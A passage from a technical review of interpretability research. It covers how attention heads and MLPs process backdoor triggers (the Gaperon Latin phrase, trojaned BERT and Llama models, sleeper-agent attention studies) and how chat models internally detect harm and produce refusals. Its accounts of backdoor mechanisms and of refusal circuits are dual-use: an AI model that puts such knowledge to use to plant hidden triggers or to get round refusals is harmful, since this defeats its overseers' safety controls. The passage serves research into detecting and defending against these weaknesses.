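Kulumba and colleagues followed the French phrase through the 8B model from input to output. The same five researchers did the other study, so the two aren't independent. Their prompts end with the phrase, so the last position is also the last of the phrase's nine tokens. In the corrupted run, random noise replaces all nine.

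Restoring the clean residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, recovered little French in the first few layers. Recovery climbed through layers 3 to 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine positions recovered about 100% from the first layer. The other tokens of the phrase therefore hold information that the last position lacks at first, and attention heads move it there within the first quarter of the model.

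To find those heads, Kulumba and colleagues patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. The largest effect was about 3% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and the ten best heads together accounted for 20% to 25% of that gap. When the prompt contained the same nine tokens in a random order, all 128 heads had almost no effect, so the heads respond to the phrase and not just to its individual tokens.

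Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some heads first join the pieces into words, and that the results for the three words then add up at the last position. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, this would explain why the phrase still works with most word orders. This is a conjecture, because they didn't identify heads for particular words.

The finding that many heads take part is probably more reliable than the figure of 3%. Noise on the trigger tokens can disrupt far more than the trigger, and in 6 of 10 test cases it made the model produce nonsense such as repeated characters or fragments of code. The researchers therefore repeated their main measurements with common English words such as "the" and "of" in place of the noise. The results agreed to within about 3 percentage points in later layers, but at layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47%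 with ordinary words. After noise, the heads in the next few layers receive meaningless input and can't finish assembling the phrase.

The single-head results come from these same early layers, and the repeated measurements did not include them, so some heads could have larger effects than the study found. Denoising heads one at a time also understates the importance of heads that work only in combination, and heads are likely to work that way when the model has to assemble a phrase from nine pieces.

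### How the early heads affect the output

Kulumba and colleagues also patched the output of each MLP at the last position. The MLP in the final layer recovered 62% of the gap, about three times as much as any other component. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it, so almost all of this effect is direct.

Direct effects add up to the whole gap when the scale is fixed, so the MLP's 62% leaves about 38% for the combined direct effects of all 1,024 heads, the other 31 MLPs and the token vector. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure each head's direct effect on the logits, and positive and negative effects could cancel within the 38%. Still, the whole switch depends on information that the early heads bring together, while most of the resulting French score comes from an MLP more than 20 layers later.

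Together, these heads resemble head D in the invented example, which detected the trigger but contributed almost nothing directly to the score. In the Gaperon model, however, many heads share this work, and each has a small total effect. Ranking heads by direct effect would probably miss them, and no single head would stand out even in a ranking by total effect.

Most MLPs between layers 5 and 30 had negative effects of 5% to 20%. A clean MLP output may not fit with the noisy activations around it, so Kulumba and colleagues don't take the negative effects to mean that these MLPs suppress French. This possible mismatch is another reason not to read the percentages as shares of a fixed total.

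Attention in layer 17 recovered 22%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Its role is unclear, because switching off its output did not reliably stop the French output. Kulumba and colleagues add the 22% to the last MLP's 62% and attribute the remaining 16% to scattered contributions and interactions. But this sum may count some influence twice, because layer 17's 22% is a total effect, which includes any influence it has through the last MLP.

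In a final test, the researchers corrupted the last position in the clean run, one layer at a time. Corrupting it with noise removed all of the French preference, and using ordinary words removed about 95%. This is unsurprising in late layers, because the model makes its prediction from that position. The result at layer 5 is more informative, because the other eight tokens of the phrase were still intact and later heads could have read them again. They evidently did not do so to any useful extent, so the model seems to have only one chance to assemble the phrase at the last position.

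### The signal that language probes miss

The signal passes through more than 20 layers between the early heads and the last MLP. To examine it in these layers, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe for each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the residual stream, in this case whether the text is English or French. They trained the probes on 30 English sentences and their French counterparts.

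The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. On English prompts with the trigger, they gave French a probability close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, although the model was about to switch to French. The probability rose to nearly 1 only at the last layer. Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal "orthogonal" (at right angles) to the model's usual direction for French. They warn that a defence that looks for French in the middle of the model would miss the trigger.

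The researchers' own check doesn't support the geometric part of this claim. They subtracted the residual stream for each English sentence from that of its French counterpart and compared the 30 resulting directions, which agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, they found no stable English-French axis for it to be orthogonal to. They therefore rely mainly on the patching experiments.

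A simpler explanation is that the probes learned to detect the language of the text so far, rather than the language of the next word. The two are always the same in the training sentences, so a probe could learn either. They differ in a triggered prompt, where the text so far is English with a few words of Latin, so a probe that detects the language of the text would correctly output "English". The result shows that this kind of probe misses the trigger, which is useful for defence, but it doesn't show that the signal is hidden in any stronger sense. A probe trained to distinguish the real phrase from fake ones might find it easily.

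### Late shared heads or early scattered ones

One study found a few late heads that are involved in both the trigger phrase and ordinary French, while the other found many weak early heads and a decisive last MLP. Much of this difference comes from what each study measured.

| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models and languages | Three sizes, French and German | 8B, French only |
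| Corrupted prompt | Fake Latin phrase | Noise in place of the phrase |
| Value patched into a head | Average over clean prompts | Value from the matching clean prompt |
| Single heads patched | All layers | Layers 3 to 6 |
| MLPs patched | None | One per layer |
| Measure | Log probability of the first token in the new language | Average French logit minus average English logit |
| Heads found | A few, mostly in late layers | Many in early layers, each with a small effect |

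The studies gave similar results for where the model assembles the phrase. Lasnier and colleagues also patched whole layers at each token of the trigger. In the 8B model, a stable representation had formed at the last token after 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers, or roughly layers 2 to 4. Across all models, the range was 7.5% to 25%. The exception was the German phrase in the smallest model, where the signal first appeared at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12.

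Layers 2 to 4 are slightly earlier than the layers 3 to 7 that Kulumba and colleagues report, probably because the corrupted prompts are different. A fake phrase made of real words leaves the later heads working normally, as ordinary English words do. With ordinary words, Kulumba and colleagues had already recovered 47% at layer 3.

The two studies' findings on the late heads are harder to reconcile. Kulumba and colleagues patched single heads only in layers 3 to 6, so they could not have found head 27.17 by that method. They also patched each layer's whole attention output, and layer 17 stood out. This fits the other study, in which head 17.26 was among the strongest for both the French and the German phrase. But layers 27 and 30, which contain the three heads that the phrase shares with ordinary French, did not stand out.

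There are several possible reasons. Heads in the same layer can push in opposite directions and cancel out when an experimenter patches the whole layer. The measures also differ. Raising a French word's probability from 0.01% to 0.03% adds as much to its log probability as raising it from 20% to 60%, but only the second change is likely to alter the output. Lasnier and colleagues don't express their scores as a share of the gap between the two runs, so a head could rank first and still account for little of the switch.

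In the simplest account that fits both studies, many early heads assemble the phrase at the last position, the signal passes through the middle layers, and a few late heads and the last MLP turn it into French words. The probe results offer some support for this order, since the probes most clearly failed to detect the trigger in layers 17 to 26, just before head 27.17.

No experiment has tested the link between the late heads and the last MLP. Path patching from heads 27.17, 30.0 and 30.2 to that MLP would show how much of their effect passes through it. Kulumba and colleagues state that the last layer treats the phrase and ordinary French alike, but they did no patching on ordinary French prompts, which they used only for the probes and the comparison of directions. The only evidence that the two triggers share components therefore comes from the late heads.

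The early stages probably differ between the two triggers. A French passage shows its language at almost every position, and the probes detect it from the first layer, so the model does not have to assemble a particular phrase. Neither study traced how the model detects a French context. If the early heads do differ, the two triggers would resemble the two box-tracking circuits that Tang and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B, which shared more heads near the output than near the input.

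It is unclear why German gave Lasnier and colleagues their clearest ablation results but gave Kulumba and colleagues patching curves that they found too noisy to interpret and left out. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the noise to the model's weak German, and estimate that German made up less than 1% of its training data. But the German phrase works 98.3% of the time in this model, so the model can at least start writing German. The measure may also add to the noise, because it depends on a chosen list of German tokens.

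### Attention to trigger tokens

Before these studies, most work on heads in backdoored models looked at attention patterns. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained many versions of BERT to classify reviews as positive or negative. Some versions had a backdoor, so a trigger word such as "entirely" made them call a positive review negative. BERT reads the whole text at once, so every token can attend to every other token.

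The researchers looked for heads in which most tokens attend mainly to the same token, such as "brilliant" or a full stop. They then inserted the trigger and checked whether the attention moved to it. On IMDB film reviews, 79% of the backdoored models had at least one head whose attention moved from an emotional word to the trigger, compared with 10% of the clean models. For heads that normally attend to punctuation or other separators, the figures were 86% and 1%. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) describes a similar pattern in about 94% of 95 backdoored models and in none of 94 clean ones.

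Some heads in a backdoored model can attend very strongly to the trigger. In his dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) ranked heads by how much attention they gave to the trigger. The top 1% gave it 89% of their attention on average in backdoored models and 21% in clean ones. Across all heads, the averages were 12.5% and 4.2%.

Strong concentration of attention seems to depend on the type of trigger. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that when the trigger is a whole sentence, attention spreads out and no single token stands out. They instead compared the heads' attention patterns with one another. In a backdoored Llama 2, the most similar pairs of heads became even more alike when the trigger was present. For a trigger based on sentence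 structure, the 99th percentile of cosine similarity rose from 0.885 to 0.972. Some harmless heads are also very similar, so Jin and colleagues combine similarity with a gradient-based estimate of each head's importance to decide which heads are suspicious.

*Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs* also reports that a one-token trigger changed attention in a few places, while a longer trigger caused more scattered changes, mostly in layers 20 to 30. Lasnier and colleagues object to comparing a clean model with a poisoned one, as this paper does, because poisoning may change a model in ways unrelated to processing the trigger. They instead compare real and fake triggers within one model.

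These patterns don't show that the heads cause the wrong answer, since a head can attend strongly to a trigger and copy almost nothing from it. Lyu and colleagues tested for causation by removing every head whose attention had moved to the trigger. Accuracy on reviews with the trigger rose from close to zero by 22 to 32 percentage points across the four datasets, so the models still misclassified most of these reviews.

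Even this partial recovery is hard to interpret, because general damage to a backdoored model could also raise its accuracy from near zero to about 30%. There are only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. The removal was also drastic, because it blocked both each head's output and the part of the residual stream that bypasses the head. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads would help distinguish the loss of the trigger from general damage.

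Lyu later added a training objective that rewarded randomly chosen heads for attending to the trigger. In one hard case, where only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger and all of them had correct labels, this raised the success rate of a one-word trigger in BERT from 21.8% to 100%. Attention to the trigger can therefore make a backdoor much easier to learn. But the heads were chosen at random and the rest of the model trained along with them, so the result doesn't show which heads an ordinary backdoor relies on.

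*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* provides stronger causal evidence. It selects heads by their role in processing the backdoor's features, and removing about 3% of all heads reduced the trigger's success rate by more than 90%. In a model the size of Gaperon-8B, 3% would be about 30 heads. A vector built from the selected heads, applied at a single point in the model, could raise the success rate to nearly 100% on prompts without the trigger or reduce it to nearly zero on prompts with it. A backdoor can therefore depend on a small fraction of a model's heads even if, as with the Latin phrase, no single head has much effect when patched alone.

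## Harmful requests and refusal

Most chat models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, across many different wordings of the request. Harm is the concept trigger, and the refusal is the triggered output. Developers deliberately train models to refuse, much as the Gaperon developers planted their Latin phrase, but the refusal does not depend on a fixed string.

A refusal can begin with "I can't", "Sorry" or many other openings, so the logits of one or two tokens measure it only partly. Many studies instead measure how much each head adds along a direction in the model's activations.

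### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in the residual stream largely accounts for whether a chat model refuses. To find it, researchers run the model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones. They record the residual stream $x_l$ after the instruction, just before the reply begins, and subtract one average from the other:

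$$r_l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x_l(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x_l(p)$$

They repeat this for each layer and keep the direction that works best on other prompts.

Arditi and colleagues then measured each head's contribution by projecting its output onto this direction, $o \cdot r / |r|$. This projection measures the head's direct effect on an internal direction, not on the model's output. The eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests attended mainly to the instruction, which contains the harmful content.

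Models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so the difference between the averages can mix "this is harmful" with "refuse this". Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed separate directions for harm and refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons before it answers. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the end of the instruction, because the prompts used to compute them overlapped, and 0.49 during the model's reasoning. A head that writes along the refusal direction at the end of a prompt may therefore be marking harm. A single direction is also a simplification, and *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) treats it as a first-order description that researchers could extend to several directions.

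### Detection heads and refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, searched six open chat models for some heads that detect harm and others that produce refusals. They used 51 pairs of prompts, such as "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and the same sentence with "model" in place of "bomb". The two prompts in each pair have the same length, so their positions match one to one.

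To find detection heads, they measured how much attention each head pays to the changed word from the last position $n$. If $t$ is the position of that word, the score is

$$D_h = \text{mean over pairs of } \big(a^{\text{harmful}}_{n,t} - a^{\text{neutral}}_{n,t}\big)$$

The highest-scoring heads were mainly in early and middle layers. The score uses only attention, so a head could rank highly while copying almost nothing from "bomb". It also misses any head that marks the word for later heads without attending to it from the last position.

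To find refusal heads, Chu and colleagues let the model answer both prompts and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. The difference between the averages gives a direction $d_l$ for each layer. A head's score is the projection of its average output during the refusal, $\bar o_h$, onto the direction for its layer:

$$c_h = \text{mean over harmful prompts of } \bar o_h \cdot d_l$$

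This direction comes from the response, whereas Arditi and colleagues took theirs from the end of the prompt. It therefore also includes differences in tone and format between a refusal and a set of instructions. Because $d_l$ keeps its original length and residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth, the score favours later layers, which may partly explain why Chu and colleagues found refusal heads late in the model.

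Like direct logit attribution, the score has no baseline, and a separate experiment suggests that this matters. Chu and colleagues measured how much the detection heads and refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction at the last position of several kinds of prompt. Each cell lists the value for detection heads first, then the value for refusal heads.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Guanaco 7B | Qwen3 4B |
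|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.065 / 0.235 | 0.112 / 0.425 | 0.276 / 0.976 |
| Safe but harmful-looking | 0.017 / 0.145 | 0.038 / 0.173 | 0.082 / 0.356 |
| School mathematics | 0.006 / 0.117 | 0.010 / 0.084 | 0.019 / −0.054 |
| Neutral | 0.020 / 0.148 | 0.027 / 0.140 | 0.049 / 0.259 |

The detection heads' output was about three to four times as large on harmful prompts as on safe ones that look harmful, so they don't just respond to alarming words. The refusal heads in Llama 2 were less selective. Their output on neutral prompts was 63% of their output on harmful ones, so most of it doesn't depend on the prompt being harmful.

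Llama 2 also refused 69.4% of a sample of 1,000 harmful-looking but safe prompts, yet its refusal heads' output was no greater on prompts of this kind than on neutral ones. Either other components produce those refusals, or the heads' output at the end of the prompt poorly predicts what they do during the response. The harmful-looking prompts used in the two measurements came from the same dataset but may not have been the same prompts.

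### The MLP neurons in between

Chu and colleagues used the same projection to select "safety neurons" in the MLPs, and propose that these neurons carry the signal from the detection heads to the refusal heads. They argue that a neuron can't detect the harmful word because an MLP works on one position at a time. But an MLP at the position of "bomb" can respond to that word, and a head can then carry the result to the end of the prompt.

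To test the order of the components, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the top detection heads, up to 5% of all heads, and measured how much the refusal heads then contributed to the refusal direction. This contribution fell steeply, while zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect. Removing up to 3% of neurons, starting with the top safety neurons, reduced the contribution even more.

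Chu and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that the neurons play a critical part, but the comparison is uneven. In Llama 2 7B, 5% of the heads is 51, while 3% of the neurons is more than 10,000. The experiment shows that the refusal heads depend on these neurons, but establishing that the neurons carry the detection heads' signal would require path patching from the detection heads through the neurons.

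### Swapping the detection heads' outputs

Chu and colleagues also swapped the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts of a pair and measured the change in the refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction. The forward test (noising) puts the outputs from the neutral prompt into the run on the harmful prompt, and the backward test (denoising) does the reverse. The table gives each change as a share of the original gap between the two prompts. The interaction effect is the forward share minus the backward share.

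| Model | Forward | Backward | Interaction effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | −35.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | −36.0 |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | −20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | −40.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | −17.5 |

In five of the six models, the swap accounted for 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in the forward direction and 39.4% to 70.6% in the backward direction. The detection heads' outputs therefore affect what the refusal heads write.

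The route of this effect is less clear. Chu and colleagues describe the procedure as holding "all other computation fixed", but when they discuss the result, they mention only fixing everything upstream. Taken literally, the first description would freeze the refusal heads too, so their output couldn't change. The second fits the results better and amounts to ordinary activation patching. In that case, the percentages are total effects on the refusal heads, including any routes through safety neurons. The experiment also lacks a control that swaps randomly chosen heads, and it measures an internal signal, not whether the model refuses.

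Chu and colleagues don't explain why the two directions differ. The interaction effect is negative in every model, so the detection heads matter less when the rest of the model has processed the harmful word. This would happen in an OR arrangement, where other components also respond to "bomb", perhaps heads just below the cut-off or the refusal heads themselves, which can attend directly to the word. Saturation would produce the same pattern. If the refusal heads' output levels off once the signal is strong, weakening a strong signal changes the output much less than adding to a weak one.

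The forward figures also give a bypass effect of about two thirds to four fifths of the gap in the first five models. Most of the harmful word's influence on the refusal heads can therefore reach them without passing through the selected detection heads.

In the sixth model, Llama 3 8B, nearly all of it could. The gap was also much smaller there, which makes the percentages less reliable. Chu and colleagues suggest that the pathway in this model is more diffuse or partly bypasses the detection heads. Zeroing the detection heads still reduced the refusal heads' output. These results could both hold if the refusal heads depend on something the detection heads write for both prompts, which zeroing removes but swapping does not.

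Reblitz-Richardson found a similar asymmetry in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 16, patching in content from a harmful request raised the refusal signal by 0.142, but content from a harmless request lowered it by only 0.014, which was indistinguishable from zero. Harmless content did measurably lower the signal at layers 8, 12 and 14. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal is determined before layer 16 in this model. If the same is true of Llama 3, some of the heads that Chu and colleagues swapped may have acted too late to reverse the refusal. But this is only a possible explanation, because the two studies patched different components in different versions of the model.

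### A signal written by many heads

Reblitz-Richardson also measured which components write the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The measurements are from layer 16 of 32, at the last control token before the reply. OLMo 3 normalises the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, so a head's raw output differs from what it adds to the stream. The raw outputs summed to 3.05 times the true total, but with the normalisation included, the sum was 0.9999 times the true total.

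The leading head, 16.23, accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total score. The top ten, all in layers 11 to 16, accounted for 45%, and the top 67 accounted for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the refusal signal at this position. The signal was also distributed in Llama 3.1 8B, where MLPs supplied 30%.

The percentages for heads and MLPs are shares of different totals. The head percentages come from an adjusted score called "channel-matched specificity", which is close to the head's raw contribution (0.756 and 0.742 for the leading head). The published scores for the top ten heads add up to 45% only if head 15.15, which writes against refusal, counts as positive. The total for heads therefore appears to ignore signs, so small contributions in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, which makes the signal look more spread out.

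None of the ten heads mainly copies information about harm. Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine similarity between what each head reads and the harm direction, and found values between 0.03 and 0.26. The leading head gave 74% of its attention to instruction tokens, but what it read from the prompt was only weakly aligned with harm. A head can therefore write much of the refusal signal without detecting harm well.

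### Sparse or distributed refusal

Chu and colleagues describe a circuit with a few kinds of specialised heads, while Reblitz-Richardson describes a broad signal with no dominant head. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Chu and colleagues selected a fixed share of heads, usually the top 3%, which always produces a small set, even if the signal is distributed. They did not measure how much of the whole refusal signal those heads supply. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31 heads, and in OLMo 3 the top 31 would account for between 45% and 80% of the total score.

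The studies also examined heads at different token positions. Chu and colleagues chose detection heads by their attention from the end of the prompt and refusal heads by what they write during the response. Reblitz-Richardson measured only what heads write before the response begins. A detection head may contribute little at that point but still influence heads that contribute more.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) illustrates this last possibility. Frank studied political censorship and refusals of harmful requests using pairs of sensitive and neutral prompts. In Qwen3-8B, head 17.17 attends to the sensitive word but supplies less than 1% of the direct attribution to the output, ranking 292nd of 1,152 heads. Removing it still reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads Frank tested.

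The head's total effect was also small. Replacing its output with the value from the neutral prompt (noising) closed 1.13% of the gap between the two prompts in how well the model predicted an ordinary answer, and the reverse swap had an effect of 0.34%. Noising had the larger effect here, unlike in the experiment by Chu and colleagues, which suggests that this head's output works together with other information from the sensitive prompt. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 requests when the head with the same apparent role was removed, so an effect on later heads doesn't guarantee an effect on the response.

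Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) use "sparse" in another way in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They studied whole attention layers and MLPs in four models, and looked for a subset that reproduced the effect of an intervention on the refusal direction. Between 28% and 48% of the components before the chosen layer reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect. In Qwen3-4B, the subset contained four attention layers and seven MLPs, out of 39 components.

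These subsets wrote only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, and many components with small contributions wrote the rest. A small subset of components can therefore be enough to control refusal even when the signal comes from many components. The study also counts a whole attention layer as one component, although it may contain dozens of heads.

### Attention inside the model, MLPs at the output

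Siu and colleagues found that attention layers made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction in all four models. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLPs in Qwen3-4B made negative contributions. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) instead used gradients to estimate how components affect refusal in the model's output, and found the strongest effects in MLP outputs in every model and harm category it analysed.

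*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared direct and total effects on the logits of refusal tokens in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces each MLP with several smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Direct attribution showed that the experts in layer 18 added 2.5 to the refusal score, those in layer 17 subtracted 3.0, and attention in layer 18 subtracted 2.0. A gradient-based estimate of total effects gave +9.5 for the layer-18 experts and −8.9 for attention in the same layer, with every other layer near zero. The layer-17 experts had the largest direct effect of the three but almost no total effect, so direct attribution alone would greatly overstate their importance.

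These findings fit the pattern in Gaperon-8B, where heads assemble the signal for French and the last MLP produces most of the French score. But they come from different models and methods, and none of the studies traces the path from the heads that write the refusal direction to the MLPs that promote refusal tokens.

The depth of the heads involved in refusal varies by model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that write a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals due to missing knowledge. In Llama and Qwen models, the top heads were in the last fifth of the layers, while in Gemma they were spread between 12% and 60% of the way through the layers.

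The term "refusal head" has no settled meaning. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, use it for heads in Qwen3-4B that attend to the empty space left for reasoning when a user has switched reasoning off. The most influential of these were in the lower layers, whereas Chu and colleagues place refusal heads late in the model. The two sets of heads may have little in common, because Yan and colleagues selected heads by where they attend and Chu and colleagues by what they write. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a refusal probe to score each head's output separately in reasoning models, and found that a small fraction of heads push against refusal. Like any projection, this score captures only what a head writes along one direction, although the paper presents it as a measure of causal impact.

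### Harm or moral wrongness

When a model refuses a harmful request, the concept that triggers the refusal could be harm in particular or moral wrongness more broadly. Reblitz-Richardson tested which it was in OLMo 3 with matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. The experiment patched information from one request into the other, but only along directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text.

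A patch restricted to 16 moral directions changed the model's moral-judgment signal 66% as much as an unrestricted patch did, but the refusal signal only 24% as much. A patch restricted to a single harm direction changed the refusal signal 33% as much. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on harm and makes little use of the model's other representations of morality.

The result for harm is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the harm direction accounted for only about a third of the effect on refusal. The refusal results also come from only 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgment included zero. In Llama 3.1, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction accounted for 59% of the effect on refusal. Refusal may therefore have a broader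 trigger in some models than in others.

It is also unclear whether models use one mechanism for every kind of harm. For each of five categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content), *C-ΔΘ* selected the 20% of MLP output channels in Llama 3.1 8B with the largest estimated effect on refusal. The average Jaccard index between categories was 0.57, compared with 0.11 for random sets of that size. The shared channels could detect harm in general or just help to produce the words of a refusal. The selected channels were mostly in layers 1 to 6 and in the last layer, so comparing the overlap between categories in these two groups would help to distinguish the possibilities.

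## Heads that decide whether to respond and where to look

In a refusal, the decision to respond is hard to separate from the content of the response. The two are easier to measure separately when a model has to report whether something happened and, if so, where. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They added a concept directly to the residual stream instead of writing it into the prompt, so the prompt is identical with and without the concept and cannot explain a difference between the runs.

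### The injected-concept task

The task builds on one from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), in which a model has to notice and name a concept that an experimenter has injected. In the newer version, the prompt lists ten words, as in "TOKEN 0: assess TOKEN 1: explore", and explains that a researcher may have injected a concept at one of them. The model must answer with the number of the affected word or "none".

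To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", Zou and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the end of "Tell me about bread." They subtracted the average for many other English words and scaled the result to length 1. Injecting this vector $v$ at position $p$ changes the residual stream there to

$$\tilde x_p = x_p + \alpha\,|x_p|\,v$$

The experiments used the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy in each model: layer 3 with $\alpha = 3$ for Qwen3-4B, layer 0 with $\alpha = 6$ for Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 0 with $\alpha = 5$ for Gemma 3 12B. The added vector is thus three to six times as long as the original one. The model's answer is whichever of the eleven allowed responses has the highest logit at the first output position, so the model can't infer the injection from text it has already written.

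The first two columns of results below are averages over six sets of labels (digits, letters and number words, each in normal and shuffled order). The last column, for random vectors of the same length, covers only digits in normal order.

| Model | Correct position after a concept injection | Correct "none" without an injection | Correct position after a random injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 0.8% |
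| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. Llama often reported injections that had not happened, and with shuffled digits it answered "none" on only 4 of the 30 prompts that had no injection. In another control, Zou and colleagues injected nothing but replaced one of the ten words with the name of the concept. The models picked out that word at most 11% of the time, so an out-of-place word isn't enough to make them choose its position.

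Zou and colleagues take the failure of random vectors as evidence that the models respond to concepts and not to any large disturbance. The comparison favours the concepts, though, because the researchers picked the 300 that worked best from the vocabulary but did not filter the random vectors. Among concepts near the bottom of their shortlist, accuracy with ordered digits was 1.7% in Qwen, 21.0% in Llama and 18.3% in Gemma. Qwen therefore located some real concepts hardly better than it located random vectors.

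### Selecting gate heads with a learned mask

In the middle layers, runs where the model will report a position start to differ at the last prompt token from runs where it will answer "none". The ten possible positions become clearly distinguishable later and quite suddenly, at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. Zou and colleagues therefore searched the middle layers for heads that affect whether the model reports a position, and called them gate heads.

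They patched heads at the last position in both directions. "Gate-on" puts outputs from the injected run into the run without an injection (denoising), and "gate-off" does the reverse (noising). Because heads can interact, the researchers selected 32 at once instead of ranking them one by one. If $o_h$ is a head's normal output and $o'_h$ its output in the other run, the patched output is

$$o_h + m_h\,(o'_h - o_h), \qquad m_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

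The values $m_h$ form a mask, which the researchers trained as follows:

1. Give every candidate head an adjustable score.
2. Set $m_h$ to 1 for the 32 heads with the highest scores and to 0 for the others, and run the patched model.
3. Measure how strongly the model prefers reporting a position to answering "none".
4. Adjust the scores to strengthen this preference for gate-on or weaken it for gate-off, and repeat.

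Choosing the top 32 has no useful gradient, so step 4 uses the gradient of the underlying scores. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The table gives the share of test answers that named any position, correct or not.

| Run | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| No injection, gate-on patch | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Injection | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
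| Injection, gate-off patch | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |

Gate-on closed 60% to 86% of the gap between the two unpatched runs, and gate-off closed 85% to 94%. The difference isn't a proper interaction effect, because the researchers trained a separate mask for each direction. The two masks shared 16 to 18 heads, while two random selections from the same layers would share 5 to 8.

The signal to report a position is fairly spread out within the layers searched, since the 32 gate heads make up a quarter of the heads in those layers in Llama and Gemma, and a seventh in Qwen. Zou and colleagues describe the gate heads as a small group because they are only 3% to 4% of each model's heads. The researchers chose 32 because it was the smallest number they tried at which the trained masks beat random heads in all three models and both directions.

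### Router heads and the crossed patch

Far fewer heads determine which position the model names. Zou and colleagues noised each head separately in the injected run and measured how much accuracy fell. The largest losses came from what they call router heads, one or two per model in the layer where the positions become distinguishable: 24.29 and 24.31 in Qwen, 17.24 in Llama, and 29.1 and 29.11 in Gemma.

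After an injection, the router heads attend more to the token just after the affected word than to the word itself, so earlier heads must already have carried some trace of the injection there. To test whether this attention matters, the researchers forced the router heads to attend only to the token after a different word. Qwen then named that other word 63% of the time, Llama 70% and Gemma 36%. Qwen named the affected word only 2% of the time and Llama 4%, but Gemma named it 28% of the time, and more often than the other word for digits and number words in normal order. Gemma must therefore have other ways to locate an injection.

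A crossed patch tests both groups of heads together. The experimenter starts with a run without an injection, then replaces the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another word.

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word from the router heads' run | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
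| The word from the gate heads' run | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each of the other eight words, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

When the models named a word, it was usually the router heads' word, although in Llama the eight unrelated words together made up a third of all answers. Patching the router heads alone only slightly changed how often the models named any word, from 10.6% to 14.1% in Qwen, from 37.2% to 42.7% in Llama and from 12.2% to 9.8% in Gemma. Location information is therefore rarely enough to produce a report.

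Most of the gate heads' effect reaches the answer without passing through the router heads, perhaps through MLPs or straight to the logits. The gate heads therefore don't work mainly by letting the router heads' signal through, as the term "gate" might suggest. In the same experiments, Zou and colleagues repeated the gate-on patch while holding the router heads at their outputs from the run without an injection. Position reports still rose to 36.2% in Qwen, 67.7% in Llama and 42.7% in Gemma, so holding the router heads fixed removed only about 18%, 5% and 39% of the gate heads' effect, respectively. The selection procedure may have encouraged this result, since the researchers fixed the router heads' attention on the correct token while they trained the gate-on mask.

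### Why some concepts are easier to locate

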